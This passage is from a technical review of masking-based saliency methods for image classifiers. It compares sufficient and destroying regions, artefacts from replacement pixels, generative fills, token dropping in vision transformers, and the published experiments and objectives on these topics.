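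Low-resolution masks work for a similar reason. Each cell of Fong and Vedaldi's 28 × 28 mask covers 8 × 8 pixels, so the program can't select only the pixels that happen to lower the score. But it also can't select a detail smaller than a cell. Wagner and colleagues give the example of diabetic eye disease, where the evidence can be a bleeding blood vessel only a few pixels wide.

The total-variation penalty discourages irregular masks. Dabkowski and Gal compute it by squaring the difference between each pair of neighbouring mask values and adding up the results:

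TV(M) = Σ (M_{i,j} − M_{i,j+1})² + Σ (M_{i,j} − M_{i+1,j})²

The total variation of a mask of zeros and ones is the number of neighbouring pixel pairs with different values. A solid rectangle of 20 × 25 pixels inside the image has a total variation of 90, the length of its border. Scattering the same 500 pixels so that no two touch raises the total variation to 2,000.

This strongly favours compact regions, whether or not the classifier's evidence is compact. Twenty separate seals have a much longer border than one patch of the same total area, so the penalty may cause the program to leave some of them out of a destroying region. Fong and Vedaldi found that their method marked nothing as salient when objects were very small, and they attributed this to the penalties on size and total variation. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* shows that a strong penalty removes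 artefacts but can also remove real evidence.

Cropping avoids replacement pixels. Dabkowski and Gal cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the region, enlarge it to the classifier's input size, and run the classifier on the result. But the rectangle usually includes pixels outside the region, and enlarging it changes the object's size and often its proportions. If the region consists of one seal's face on the left and another on the right, the rectangle may contain almost the whole photograph. Cropping also can't test a destroying region in the middle of an image, because removing the middle leaves a hole.

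Wagner and colleagues wanted to keep the full resolution, so they restricted the neurons' responses instead. A neuron may respond to the edited image only if it responded to the original, and no more strongly than it did there. During gradient descent, the program ignores any derivative that would push a neuron past this limit. The search for an absent class succeeded for all of the photographs without the restriction, and for at most 0.2% of them with it.

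This approach requires access to the network's internals, and the experiment tested only the search that builds up evidence for a class, not the one that destroys it. The restriction might also block some genuine effects. If hiding one animal makes a neuron respond more strongly to another, the method can't use this effect, even though it is part of how the classifier works.

### Filling the gap with generated content

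Instead of making the mask smoother, one can make the fill more realistic. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* introduced a method called FIDO, short for "Fill-In the DropOut region". It assigns each pixel a probability of staying visible, draws random masks from these probabilities, and fills the hidden parts using a generator that sees the visible parts. With s for the log-odds of the class in the filled image, the two objectives are:

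Sufficient region: minimise the average of −s + λ · (number of visible pixels)

Destroying region: minimise the average of s + λ · (number of replaced pixels)

(The paper prints the two size penalties the other way round, which would reward large regions and appears to be a mistake.)

All probabilities start at 0.5, and the program adjusts them by gradient descent for 300 steps, which takes about a minute per image. The final probabilities are the saliency map.

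Each FIDO mask either keeps a pixel or replaces it, so it can't fade thousands of pixels by 2% each. But scattered pixels can still cause artefacts, and some small artefacts remained even with CA-GAN. FIDO therefore still uses a total-variation penalty and a mask of 56 × 56 cells.

They estimated the number of artefacts by measuring how much of each map lay outside a box that people had drawn around the object. Across 1,971 ImageNet photographs, CA-GAN had the lowest share outside the box of the six kinds of fill. This supports using a good generator, but the measure has weaknesses. It counts real evidence in the background as an artefact, such as snow when a classifier uses it to recognise polar bears. In one of the paper's examples, the map for a tench, a kind of fish, includes part of the net around it, which the researchers regard as relevant context. The measure would also give a perfect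 score to a map consisting of a single pixel on the object.

### When the generator puts the evidence back

A good generator can restore the evidence that the mask was meant to remove. In another test in the FIDO paper, random pixels were removed from 1,000 photographs and the gaps were filled in different ways. The classifier gave the correct class a higher probability when CA-GAN or a second generative model filled the gaps than when simpler methods did. The paper treats this as an advantage, because removing random pixels shouldn't make an object unrecognisable. But it is a problem when we want to know how the classifier responds without a particular part of the object.

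The photograph of a seal scores 0.97 in full and 0.60 when we hide only the face. Suppose a generator fills in the hidden area using the flippers and the beach. Nine times out of ten, it paints a convincing new face and the score is 0.97. Otherwise, it paints a rock and the score is 0.60. The average is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.933. At a threshold of 0.9, the face was a destroying region with the original fill, but it isn't with the generator's.

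Replacement pixels also change sufficient regions. If a classifier recognises seals only by their faces, flippers on a grey background would score close to 0. But the score may be above 0.9 if a generator adds a face to the flippers. The flippers then count as a sufficient region even though the classifier ignores them, because the generator connects flippers with seals.

When we fill the hidden pixels with grey, we test what the classifier can recognise from the visible ones. A generator instead predicts the hidden pixels from the visible ones, so we test what the generator and classifier can infer together. A better generator tends to make the SSR smaller and the SDR larger, because it can fill in whatever the visible pixels make likely.

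The argument for generators is that a classifier's behaviour is not well defined for images unlike its training data, so explanations shouldn't depend on such images. This is a good reason to distrust a score on a grey background, but a score on a generated background may reflect the generator as well as the classifier. A generator that paints a plausible scene *without* the object would suit destroying regions better than one that paints the most likely scene, if the goal is to find out which pixels the classifier uses.

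### Networks that can skip patches

Convolutional networks slide small filters over a complete grid of pixels, so every removed pixel needs a replacement value. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It can process any number of tokens, so we can hide a patch by dropping its token, without using a reference image.

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 quickly changed its predictions even when they blacked out the least salient patches first. When they dropped the tokens for missing patches from ViT-S, it kept its predictions even with large parts of the image missing, and when it did change them, the new class was usually related to the old one. Blacking out patches also did less harm to ViT-S than to ResNet-50, but dropping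 tokens worked better. Training ResNet-50 on images with missing patches also reduced its bias, but a retrained network may rely on different evidence than the original.

Dropping tokens can only remove whole patches, and Jain and colleagues couldn't combine it with Fong and Vedaldi's search, which requires mask values between 0 and 1. The remaining tokens also keep their position information, so the shape of the gap could in principle still influence the prediction.

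Later papers differ on how well ignoring masked patches solves the problem. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes dropping masked tokens as free of missingness bias. It shows partly masked images that vision transformers classify correctly this way, while ResNet-50 assigns them plausible but wrong classes. Sridhar and colleagues modified a vision transformer to ignore missing patches in three collections of medical images and compared this with a simple correction of the original network's output. The correction often reduced the bias more, which implies that ignoring patches had not removed all of it.

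They measure bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class for complete and for masked images. If it predicts "tumour" for half of the complete scans but only a tenth of the masked ones, the measure is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.37. The measure is 0 when the two shares are equal, even if the classifier misclassifies many individual scans.

The correction multiplies the logits by a fixed matrix and adds a constant to each. Sridhar and colleagues choose the matrix and constants so that the predictions for masked images match those for the complete images as closely as possible. They do this even when the mask hides the tumour, so the correction may end up favouring "tumour" when the evidence for it is gone. A region that contains the whole tumour could then appear not to be destroying.

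## What the regions look like in trained classifiers

### How many sufficient regions a photograph has

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, counted the sufficient regions in each of the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set, using the older network VGGNet. They divided each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and hid patches by blacking them out. A region counted as sufficient if showing it alone kept at least 90% of the network's confidence on the full photograph.

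They used beam search, which follows several promising combinations of patches at once. The widest version starts with the 15 patches that an ordinary saliency map ranks highest. It extends each in 15 ways by adding another highly ranked patch, keeps the 15 highest-scoring combinations, and repeats this until their scores reach the threshold.

For 80% of the photographs, the search found a sufficient region of at most ten patches (about 20% of the image). The ten patches ranked highest by Grad-CAM or I-GOS, two ordinary saliency methods, were enough for only about half of the photographs.

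Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sufficient regions per photograph if no two may share a patch, and 4.51 if two regions may share one patch. But these averages don't fit the distribution in the same paper:

| Sufficient regions found | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shared patches | 79% | 15% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| At most one shared patch | 59% | 16% | 8% | 5% | 2% |

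The remaining 3% of photographs would need more than 20 separate regions each for the average in the first row to be 1.87, but the reported variance of about 1 rules that out. If the distribution is right, only about a fifth of the photographs have two or more separate sufficient regions. The true share could be higher, because the search can miss regions.

Smaller regions were sufficient when the removed patches were blurred instead of blacked out. Shitole and colleagues suspect that black patches create false edges that lower the score, but the blur may also have left some evidence visible.

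*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) applies the same approach to a different kind of patch, the superpixel, which is an irregular group of similar neighbouring pixels. With a different network (ResNet50), a blurred background and the same 90% rule, the search again found several minimal sufficient regions in a single photograph.

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake object to this rule because a region can pass without getting the same top class as the photograph. At 90%, this can only happen when the network's confidence is low. If the photograph scores more than 0.56, the region must score more than 0.5, so no other class can score higher. But if the photograph scores 0.20, a region with 0.18 passes even if another class gets 0.30.

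### What a single map leaves out

A saliency map with two bright areas doesn't show whether the classifier needs both or whether either is enough. Shitole and colleagues designed the structured attention graph to show the difference. The graph starts with up to three sufficient regions that overlap as little as possible. Below each region, it shows what remains after removing one patch, with the classifier's new confidence, and then does the same for the smaller regions.

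In one example, VGGNet classifies a photograph of a seashore as "shopping cart". Its confidence in that label is above 83% when a fence and its reflection in the water are both visible, but only 52% with the fence alone, and the reflection alone is not enough either. The graph therefore shows them as joint evidence.

Shitole and colleagues tested whether such graphs help people by dividing 60 students into three groups. One group saw the graphs, and the other two saw saliency maps from either I-GOS or Grad-CAM. Each student answered ten questions about which of two partly hidden versions of a photograph would get the higher confidence from the classifier. The students with graphs got 8.6 right on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS and 5.3 for Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5 on average, so the single maps barely helped with this task.

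The comparison favours the graphs, though, because they list the classifier's confidence for many partly hidden images, which is very close to what the students were asked. The program also highlighted the relevant parts of the graph when a student clicked on an answer. Another 40 students used reduced versions. Those without the highlighting did worse than students with the full version, but still significantly better than the groups with single maps. Those who saw only the sufficient regions, without the smaller regions below them, also did worse than students with the full version, so the benefit didn't come only from seeing several sufficient regions.

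### Pixels that people cannot recognise

A region that is sufficient for a classifier can be meaningless to a person. Carter, Jain and colleagues studied this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), using CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Their search hides each remaining pixel in turn, permanently removes the one whose loss lowers the classifier's confidence least, and repeats. Removed pixels are replaced with the dataset's average colour.

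At a threshold of 0.99, the sufficient regions had on average less than 5% of the pixels. Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5% of every image, or about 51 pixels, and measured the accuracy of three networks:

| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network trained only on selected 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
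| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

The networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images. Four people who tried to classify 100 of these reduced images were right 19.2% of the time, while people classify about 94% of the full images correctly. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that contain nothing a person would recognise.

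They found the same problem in ImageNet photographs with the network Inception v3. At a threshold of 0.9, the sufficient regions covered 9.14% of the image on average, and their pixels were mostly outside the object. The pixels were mainly on the edge of the plate and the table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and were in the sky for a traffic light.

Carter and colleagues argue that the data, as well as the networks, are to blame for overconfidence on strange images. Their main evidence is in the last column of the table. If a new network can learn the classes from the selected pixels alone and then classify new images, the pixels must contain patterns that predict the label. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using such patterns. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for the original.

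However, the original network processed the whole image to select the pixels, so their positions may reveal its prediction. If it always kept pixels at the top for "ship" and at the bottom for "frog", for example, a new network could learn the classes from the positions even if the colours were useless. Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the predicted class rather than the true one, so the true label could not leak into images that the network had misclassified. But the predictions were right more than 92% of the time, so the pixels' positions could still reveal most of the true labels.

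The random pixels avoid this problem. Networks trained on a random 5% of each image reached 50% to 54% accuracy, far above the 10% expected from guessing. So a few dozen pixels contain a lot of information about the class, but it is unclear how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the pixels' content and how much from their positions.

The selected pixels also worked poorly for other networks trained on full images. One ResNet18 classified its own selection with 94.8% accuracy, but on the same pixels a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, reached 25.8%, and VGG16 reached 27.5%. Carter and colleagues conclude that the data contain many different patterns and that each network learns its own. Artefacts could also explain the drop, because although the kept pixels have their original colours, scattered dots on a plain background form a pattern that no photograph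 contains, and each network may respond to it differently.

Averaging the outputs of several networks made the sufficient regions larger, which Carter and colleagues regard as an improvement. Hiding a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing also made the regions larger. It raised accuracy on distorted images by about 6 percentage points but lowered accuracy on normal images by 1 to 3 points.

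Later work is less alarming, at least in part. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept 10% of each image's pixels, the average probability of the class was still 74.2% for ViT-B/16 and 76.3% for DeiT-III-B/16, both vision transformers. They describe the regions as sparse but meaningful. *I Am Big, You Are Little* cites tests in which the regions found by ReX almost always lay inside the object or overlapped it. These studies used different networks and search methods, so they don't show that newer networks have stopped relying on meaningless pixels. ReX divides an image into rectangles before it ranks pixels, so it may be less likely to find scattered dots.

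### Small pieces that people can recognise

People can also recognise objects from small or low-resolution crops. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until most people could no longer name the object. The last recognisable version is called a minimal recognisable image. It resembles a minimal sufficient region for people, except that it is always a rectangle and may be less sharp than the original. Because it is a crop, it needs no replacement pixels.

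At this point, a tiny further reduction can make the object unrecognisable. If 90% of people recognise one crop and 20% recognise a slightly smaller one, the recognition gap is 0.7. On the same crops, the average gap was 0.71 for people but 0.14 for the computer models of the time. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on features that the models did not use.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, pointed out that people had chosen the crops, and repeated the experiment with crops chosen by a neural network, BagNet-33. The search always kept the crop with the highest score and stopped when every smaller crop scored below 0.5. On the original photographs, the network's average gap was 0.99. In one case, its probability for "glasses" fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single step.

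Whoever chooses the crops always has a positive gap, because the search stops exactly where that person or network starts to fail. Others may have failed earlier or may still succeed. A small gap on crops chosen by people is therefore weak evidence of a missing ability, though this doesn't explain why the network's gap was so close to 1. People and networks can both recognise small pieces of an image, but they need different pieces. In another study discussed by Funke and colleagues, a network chose the crops and people had the small gap.

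The useful features are also small in sketches, which contain little texture. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* reports that networks classifying sketches gained little from features larger than 47 × 47 pixels. A feature of that size covers at most 4% to 5% of the image. A sufficient region may be larger, because a network can combine several features.

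### Which region is larger

In Dabkowski and Gal's photograph of seals, the SDR is much larger than the SSR. But Wagner and colleagues found that the deletion game generally marks fewer pixels than the preservation game. They compared the masks by eye, and Dabkowski and Gal discuss a single photograph, so we can't infer the typical ratio from either result. Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement.

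The threshold could explain Dabkowski and Gal's result. In the earlier log-odds example, a sufficient region had to add at least 6.8, while a destroying region only had to remove a little more than 1.3 from a photograph that scored 0.97. But if destroying means lowering the score to 0.02, so that almost no evidence is left, the region has to remove 7.4. The SDR is then at least as large as the SSR, even if no evidence is redundant. Their SDR removed nearly all signs of seals, which suggests a similarly strict threshold.

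The threshold doesn't explain Wagner and colleagues' result as easily. They tried up to 13 penalties on the size of the mask. They stopped the deletion game when the top class changed, and the preservation game when the original class came first. In a nearly neutral grey image, a little evidence should be enough to put a class first. If the full photograph scores 0.97 for "seal" and 0.02 for "sea lion", the "seal" logit leads by 3.9, and a destroying region has to remove all of that lead. So if patches added to the lead independently, we would expect the SDR to be the larger region.

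Wagner and colleagues' example of similar dog breeds offers a better explanation. The fur and body might support all breeds equally, while the ears distinguish a beagle from the others. A region that is sufficient for "beagle" then needs the ears plus enough of the body to rule out cats and sofas, but hiding the ears alone may change the predicted breed. This is because the predicted class must score higher than every other class, so the prediction changes if any one of them overtakes it.

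Wagner and colleagues also started the search from a blank image, and the masks that built up evidence for a class still had more pixels than those that suppressed it. The starting point could have affected the result because both games begin with the full photograph, so the preservation game has to remove most of it and might leave unnecessary pixels behind.

Finer masks probably make both regions smaller. Any region made of large patches is also a set of pixels, so allowing individual pixels can never make the SSR or SDR larger. Dabkowski and Gal used Fong and Vedaldi's coarse, smooth masks, while Wagner and colleagues adjusted the red, green and blue values of each pixel separately. Most of the pixels that Wagner and colleagues' deletion masks highlight lie on the object's edges. A fine mask can erase these edges and leave the rest of the object visible, but a coarse one also has to cover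 the area around them.

A mask for each colour can also remove a colour without removing the object. Wagner and colleagues tested how much VGG16 relies on colour by swapping colour channels. On average, only 8.3% of the school buses it had recognised before the swap kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans. Removing yellow may therefore be enough to destroy a "school bus" prediction, even though the shape of the bus remains. Such effects could shrink the SDR more than the SSR, but testing this directly would require running both games on the same photographs with coarse and fine masks.

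Artefacts could have the same effect. Wagner and colleagues' limit on neurons' responses makes it hard to create false evidence, but it still lets responses weaken. A few altered pixels might switch off a neuron that detects an edge, even though a person can still see the edge clearly. The limit therefore protects the preservation game better than the deletion game, and some of the small deletion masks may be artefacts.

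The size of the SDR also depends on the photograph. Redundant evidence, such as a second seal, can make it large, and that evidence isn't always part of the object. For photographs of hockey pucks and ping-pong balls, GoogLeNet kept its prediction until Wagner and colleagues' program also deleted parts of the players and their equipment. Shitole and colleagues' distribution implies that only about a fifth of ImageNet photographs have two or more separate sufficient regions, so such redundancy may be uncommon. That would fit Wagner and colleagues' finding that deletion masks are usually the smaller ones.

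### Size and position across architectures

The size of the sufficient region in the same photograph can differ greatly between networks. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake used ReX to find sufficient regions in 1,000 ImageNet photographs for 15 networks, three from each of five families. Two of the families, EVA and ViT, are vision transformers, and the other three are convolutional networks. A region counted as sufficient if the network still gave the same top class, at any confidence, when the other pixels were hidden. They set hidden pixels to 0 after the usual preprocessing. They measured accuracy on 500 of the photographs.

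| Family | Average size of the sufficient region for each network (share of image) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5.0%, 6.5%, 8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4%, 6.6%, 7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9%, 10.3%, 15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4%, 14.2%, 14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0%, 23.9%, 25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

They conclude that larger networks tend to have smaller sufficient regions, but one of the two ViT Huge networks needed 15.6% of the image, while the smaller ViT Large needed only 9.9%. The type of network doesn't determine region size either, because the smallest regions belong to a convolutional network and the next smallest to a transformer. The networks also differ in their training data and input size, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of architecture.

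Kelly, Chanchal and Blake call the networks with tiny regions "myopic" and suggest these networks may be overfitted, meaning too closely adapted to their training data. But they note that a network can have a small region only if it can classify mostly blank images, so a small region may instead be a sign of robustness.

The sizes also depend on the search. For Inception v3, the average size was 23.9% with ReX but 9.14% in Carter and colleagues' experiment, even though their regions had to reach a confidence of 0.9. Both methods set hidden pixels to 0 after preprocessing. A region with a confidence of 0.9 always keeps the top class, so for the same network and photograph, the smallest region under ReX's rule can't be larger than the smallest under Carter and colleagues' rule. The photographs were different, and Carter and colleagues chose ones that the network classified confidently, but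 the size of the gap suggests that ReX's regions for Inception are far from the smallest. Some of the differences between families might therefore reflect how well ReX works on each one.

The two regions are also in mostly different places. The researchers measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two regions' sizes. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that share no pixels. For the most accurate network in each family, the average overlap ranged from 0.14 (EVA and Inception) to 0.30 (ConvNeXt and ViT).

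Unequal sizes explain part of this. If one region covers 5.2% of an image and the other 22.4%, roughly the averages for EVA and Inception, the coefficient can't exceed 0.38 even if the smaller region lies completely inside the larger one. Regions of these sizes placed at random would have a coefficient of about 0.08. The two networks' regions therefore overlap more than chance would predict, but not by much.

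Using a different search and fill, Trędowicz and colleagues also found little agreement between their two vision transformers. The number of shared pixels divided by the number of pixels in either region was below 0.15, which corresponds to a Dice coefficient below 0.26. Masks agreed much better within an architecture than between the two, so Trędowicz and colleagues don't attribute the differences to chance variation in the search. The differences may not all be due to architecture either, since Carter and colleagues' two ResNet18 networks suggest that networks with the same design can rely on different pixels.

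Two networks can use nearly the same region and still predict different classes. In a photograph labelled "home theater", the regions for EVA and one of the ConvNeXt networks were very similar, but EVA predicted "home theater" and ConvNeXt predicted "television".

It is also unclear whether wrong predictions have larger or smaller regions than correct ones. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, the regions for wrong predictions were larger by about 2.6% of the image, after accounting for differences between the networks. Carter and colleagues found smaller regions for wrong predictions on CIFAR-10, at every threshold they tried. This surprised them because the networks were less confident when they were wrong, and so should have needed more pixels to reach the threshold. ReX has no such threshold, and the images, networks and search methods also differed, so any of these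 differences could explain the contradiction.

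## Choosing one definition or requiring both

A classifier may recognise polar bears only by the snow around them. One could discover this by testing the classifier on photographs that show only a bear or only snow. Dabkowski and Gal suggest using a saliency map of an ordinary photograph instead. Whether the map reveals the problem depends on which definition it follows.

Suppose a bear covers 20% of a photograph and snow covers the rest. We may hide only the whole bear or all of the snow. Four classifiers label the full photograph "polar bear" with high confidence, but they need different parts of it. In the table, "complete" means both sufficient and destroying, as in Kelly and Chockler.

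| The classifier needs | SSR | SDR | Smallest complete region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the bear | bear | bear | bear |
| the snow | snow | snow | snow |
| either one | bear | bear and snow | bear and snow |
| both | bear and snow | bear | bear and snow |

No single region distinguishes all four classifiers. If the SSR is the bear, the classifier may also accept snow as a substitute. If the SDR is the bear, the classifier may also need the snow. A complete region that covers the whole photograph doesn't show whether the classifier needs both parts or either one alone is enough. Any two of the three regions together identify the classifier.

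### The case for sufficiency alone

The argument for looking only for the SSR assumes that an explanation of a label should show evidence for that label, and that a region must contain such evidence if it still gets the label when we replace everything else. If so, the SSR, as the smallest such region, shows evidence with as little else as possible.

*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) bases its masks on the SSR and explicitly leaves out any SDR component. Its search minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the class when a random training photograph fills the space outside the mask. The bear might therefore have to be recognisable in a kitchen or on a street.

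The second premise holds only if the replacement pixels contribute no evidence. Trędowicz and colleagues, who also search only for sufficient regions, accept this limitation and advise readers to interpret their masks as sufficient when combined with the particular fill used.

The main objection is that a sufficient region can leave out a second cue. For the classifier that accepts either part, the SSR is the bear, so the map looks correct even though the classifier would also label an empty snowfield "polar bear". *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) raises the same problem for a photograph of several dogs. A map that covers any one dog may preserve the classification, but changing that dog alone would not alter it. Its method therefore adds a term to the objective for how the classifier responds to the part of the image outside the mask.

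Defenders of the SSR can reply that it was never meant to show all the evidence, and that one can search for more sufficient regions, as Shitole and colleagues did. Listing the bear and the snow separately would be more informative than a single map of both. However, a search can fail to find a second region that exists. For a monotone classifier, a single run with the bear hidden shows whether the rest of the photograph contains a sufficient region. If the score falls below the threshold, there is none. This is the test for a destroying region, so the reply works best for someone willing to use both definitions.

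### The case for destruction alone

The argument for the SDR starts from the full photograph. Removing a part that the classifier doesn't use should hardly affect the score, and any evidence left visible can still support the class. So, again assuming a monotone classifier, if removing a region prevents a confident classification, the region must include something from every cue that would be enough alone. For the classifier that accepts either the bear or the snow, the SDR includes both and exposes the shortcut.

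The classifier might not recognise the smallest destroying region (SDR) on its own. If it needs both the bear and the snow, the SDR is only the bear, because hiding the bear is enough. A classifier that needs only the bear would produce the same map, but the one that also needs the snow would fail on a bear in a zoo without snow.

The SDR suits someone who only wants to know which part of a photograph to cover so that the label disappears, because they don't need the region to be sufficient. But this doesn't answer the objection when the map is supposed to show what the classifier can recognise.

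### The case for requiring both

Covert and colleagues describe removing the important parts and removing the unimportant parts as two reasonable ways to understand a classifier. Dabkowski and Gal wanted their maps to be as informative as possible, so they looked for a region that does well on both tests. Such a region contains enough evidence to identify the class, and the rest of the image contains too little.

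The disadvantage of requiring both is that the region can be larger. In the five-patch image of a seal, the two halves of the face (1 and 2) are sufficient together, and so are the flippers and tail (3, 4 and 5). The SSR and the SDR each have two patches, but the smallest complete region has three, for example {1, 2, 3}. This region is sufficient because it contains the face, and hiding it leaves only patches 4 and 5, which aren't sufficient. Two patches can't be enough, because the only sufficient pair is {1, 2}, and hiding it leaves the flippers and tail visible.

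A complete region can never be smaller than the SSR or the SDR. If the classifier is monotone, any SSR and any SDR share at least one patch, and their union is a complete region. If the SSR has s patches and the SDR has d, the smallest complete region therefore has at most s + d − 1 patches. In the example, this limit is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

A map of {1, 2, 3} also does not show that two patches would have sufficed. Patch 3 is included for a different reason than the other two, but all three look equally important. The obvious remedy is to show the SSR and the SDR separately.

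*SUNY*, by Xuan, Deng and colleagues, similarly computes two maps. It measures the necessity of a set of image features as the share of the original probability that the classifier loses when those features are removed, and their sufficiency as the share it keeps when everything else is removed. If the classifier gives "seal" a probability of 0.97 for the full image, 0.92 with only the face visible and 0.60 with only the face hidden, the necessity of the face is (0.97 − 0.60)/0.97 = 0.38 and its sufficiency is 0.92/0.97 = 0.95.

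The two maps helped explain mistakes by a network that identifies birds. For two species of kingfisher, the sufficiency maps highlighted the head and neck, which are characteristic of the whole family, while the necessity maps highlighted the belly, which distinguishes the species. In one photograph of a belted kingfisher, the red belly looked like that of a ringed kingfisher, and the network chose the wrong species. But a head that both species share can't be sufficient to tell them apart, so "sufficient" here is a matter of degree rather than a threshold.

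Requiring both conditions doesn't always reveal a second cue either. Kelly and Chockler prove that any two complete regions overlap if the classifier is monotone, but with other classifiers two complete regions can be entirely separate. In the photograph with a sea lion between two seals, each seal is both sufficient and destroying on its own, so each is a complete region, and a map of one would leave out the other.

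### An objective with four terms

To find a mask M that does well on both tests, Dabkowski and Gal minimise the following total:

L(M) = λ₁ · TV(M) + λ₂ · AV(M) − log p(M) + λ₃ · p(1 − M)^λ₄

Here p(M) is the probability of the class after applying the mask, and p(1 − M) is its probability after applying the inverted mask, which hides what M keeps.

- TV(M) is the total variation, which penalises irregular masks.
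- AV(M) is the average mask value, which penalises large regions.
- −log p(M) tests sufficiency. It adds only 0.03 if the visible region scores 0.97, but 0.69 if it scores 0.50 and 4.6 if it scores 0.01.
- λ₃ · p(1 − M)^λ₄ tests destruction. It is large if the rest of the image still supports the class.

The exponent λ₄ makes the last term penalise small remaining scores more heavily. With the published values λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3, the term is 1.26 when the remaining image scores 0.01 and 0.63 when it scores 0.001. Without the exponent, these values would be 0.05 and 0.005, so removing the last traces of the class would lower the objective very little. The objective therefore favours masks that remove almost all the evidence, rather than just enough to get below a threshold such as 0.9.

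The objective adds the four terms together, so a good result on one test can offset a poor result on the other, and neither condition is guaranteed. The outcome also depends on the weights. With the published values, λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 0.001, a mask that keeps the whole photograph passes both tests with a size penalty of only 0.001 and no shape penalty. A solid rectangle of 20 × 25 pixels, with a total variation of 90, would have a border penalty of 900. The masks in the paper are nonetheless clearly selective, so the software presumably scaled the terms differently from the printed formula.

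### A network that produces the mask

Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to produce masks, both for speed and because they found that masks computed by gradient descent adapt too closely to the individual image. Preventing this requires a strong smoothness penalty, which makes the masks blurry. Their network, the masking model, produces a mask directly from a photograph and a requested class. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the four-term objective over many photographs, instead of adjusting one mask at a time.

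The masking model works as follows:

1. A ResNet-50 that has already learned to classify ImageNet photographs turns the image into a coarse grid. Each position holds a list of numbers that describe what is there.
2. A filter compares each list with a learned list for the requested class. It multiplies the numbers by a factor between 0 and 1, which is small where the content doesn't match the class.
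3. Further layers repeatedly double the resolution of the grid, using finer details from earlier parts of the ResNet.
4. The last layer produces two numbers, a and b, for each cell, and the mask value is |a| / (|a| + |b|). For example, 3 and −1 give 0.75. The program then enlarges the mask fourfold to the size of the photograph.

Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate masking model for each of three classifiers, using 250,000 photographs. Once trained, a masking model can process more than 100 photographs per second without access to the classifier.

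At first, the masking model always marked the dominant object, whatever class was requested. This worked because the requested class had always been the correct label. The model was then given a fake class 30% of the time, with only the size penalty applied in those cases. It could reduce that penalty only by returning a blank mask, so its output had to depend on the requested class. In the published examples, it marked nothing when the requested class was an Irish setter or a street sign that wasn't in the photograph. When the requested class was a desk, it left out a cat.

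This trick leaves the classifier out of the objective when the class is fake, so the masking model learns to return a blank mask even if the classifier would treat some region as evidence for that class. Wagner and colleagues' unrestricted search found evidence for an absent class in every photograph they tried. A blank mask for "Irish setter" may therefore show only that the masking model has learned which objects are present.

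Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the masking model may have biases. They also trained a masking model from random weights on CIFAR-10, and its masks were still easy to interpret, so the method doesn't depend on a pretrained ResNet. This result doesn't prove that each mask describes the classifier correctly, but anyone with access to the classifier can easily check a mask by running the classifier once with the mask and once with its inverse.

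Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested whether masking models benefit from both conditions. They compared objectives based on only the visible region, only the rest of the image, or both. For the rest of the image, they either lowered the probability of the class or made the classifier as uncertain as possible by raising the entropy of its output.

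Combining sufficiency with high entropy worked best. Models trained only for destruction did extremely poorly when the classifier's weights stayed fixed. The paper notes that masks can exploit a fixed classifier's vulnerability to small disturbances, so artefacts may explain the poor results.

In a further variant, Phang and colleagues continued to train the classifier on masked images. With both conditions, a box drawn around the mask failed to match the object in 33.4% of photographs, compared with 35.7% for a fixed classifier. But such a mask shows what any classifier might use rather than what a particular one does use. The measure also scores masks by how well they locate the object. If a classifier recognises polar bears by the snow, a mask that correctly marks the snow would count as a failure.

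### Weighing the conditions with α

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* controls the balance between the two conditions with a single number, α. For a set of features S, let Δ_suf be the distance between the model's original output and its output when only S is visible. Let Δ_nec be the distance between its output when S is hidden and the baseline output. The combined measure is

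Δ_uni = α · Δ_suf + (1 − α) · Δ_nec

and the task is to find the set of at most τ features for which it is smallest. With α = 1, only sufficiency counts, and with α = 0, only necessity does.

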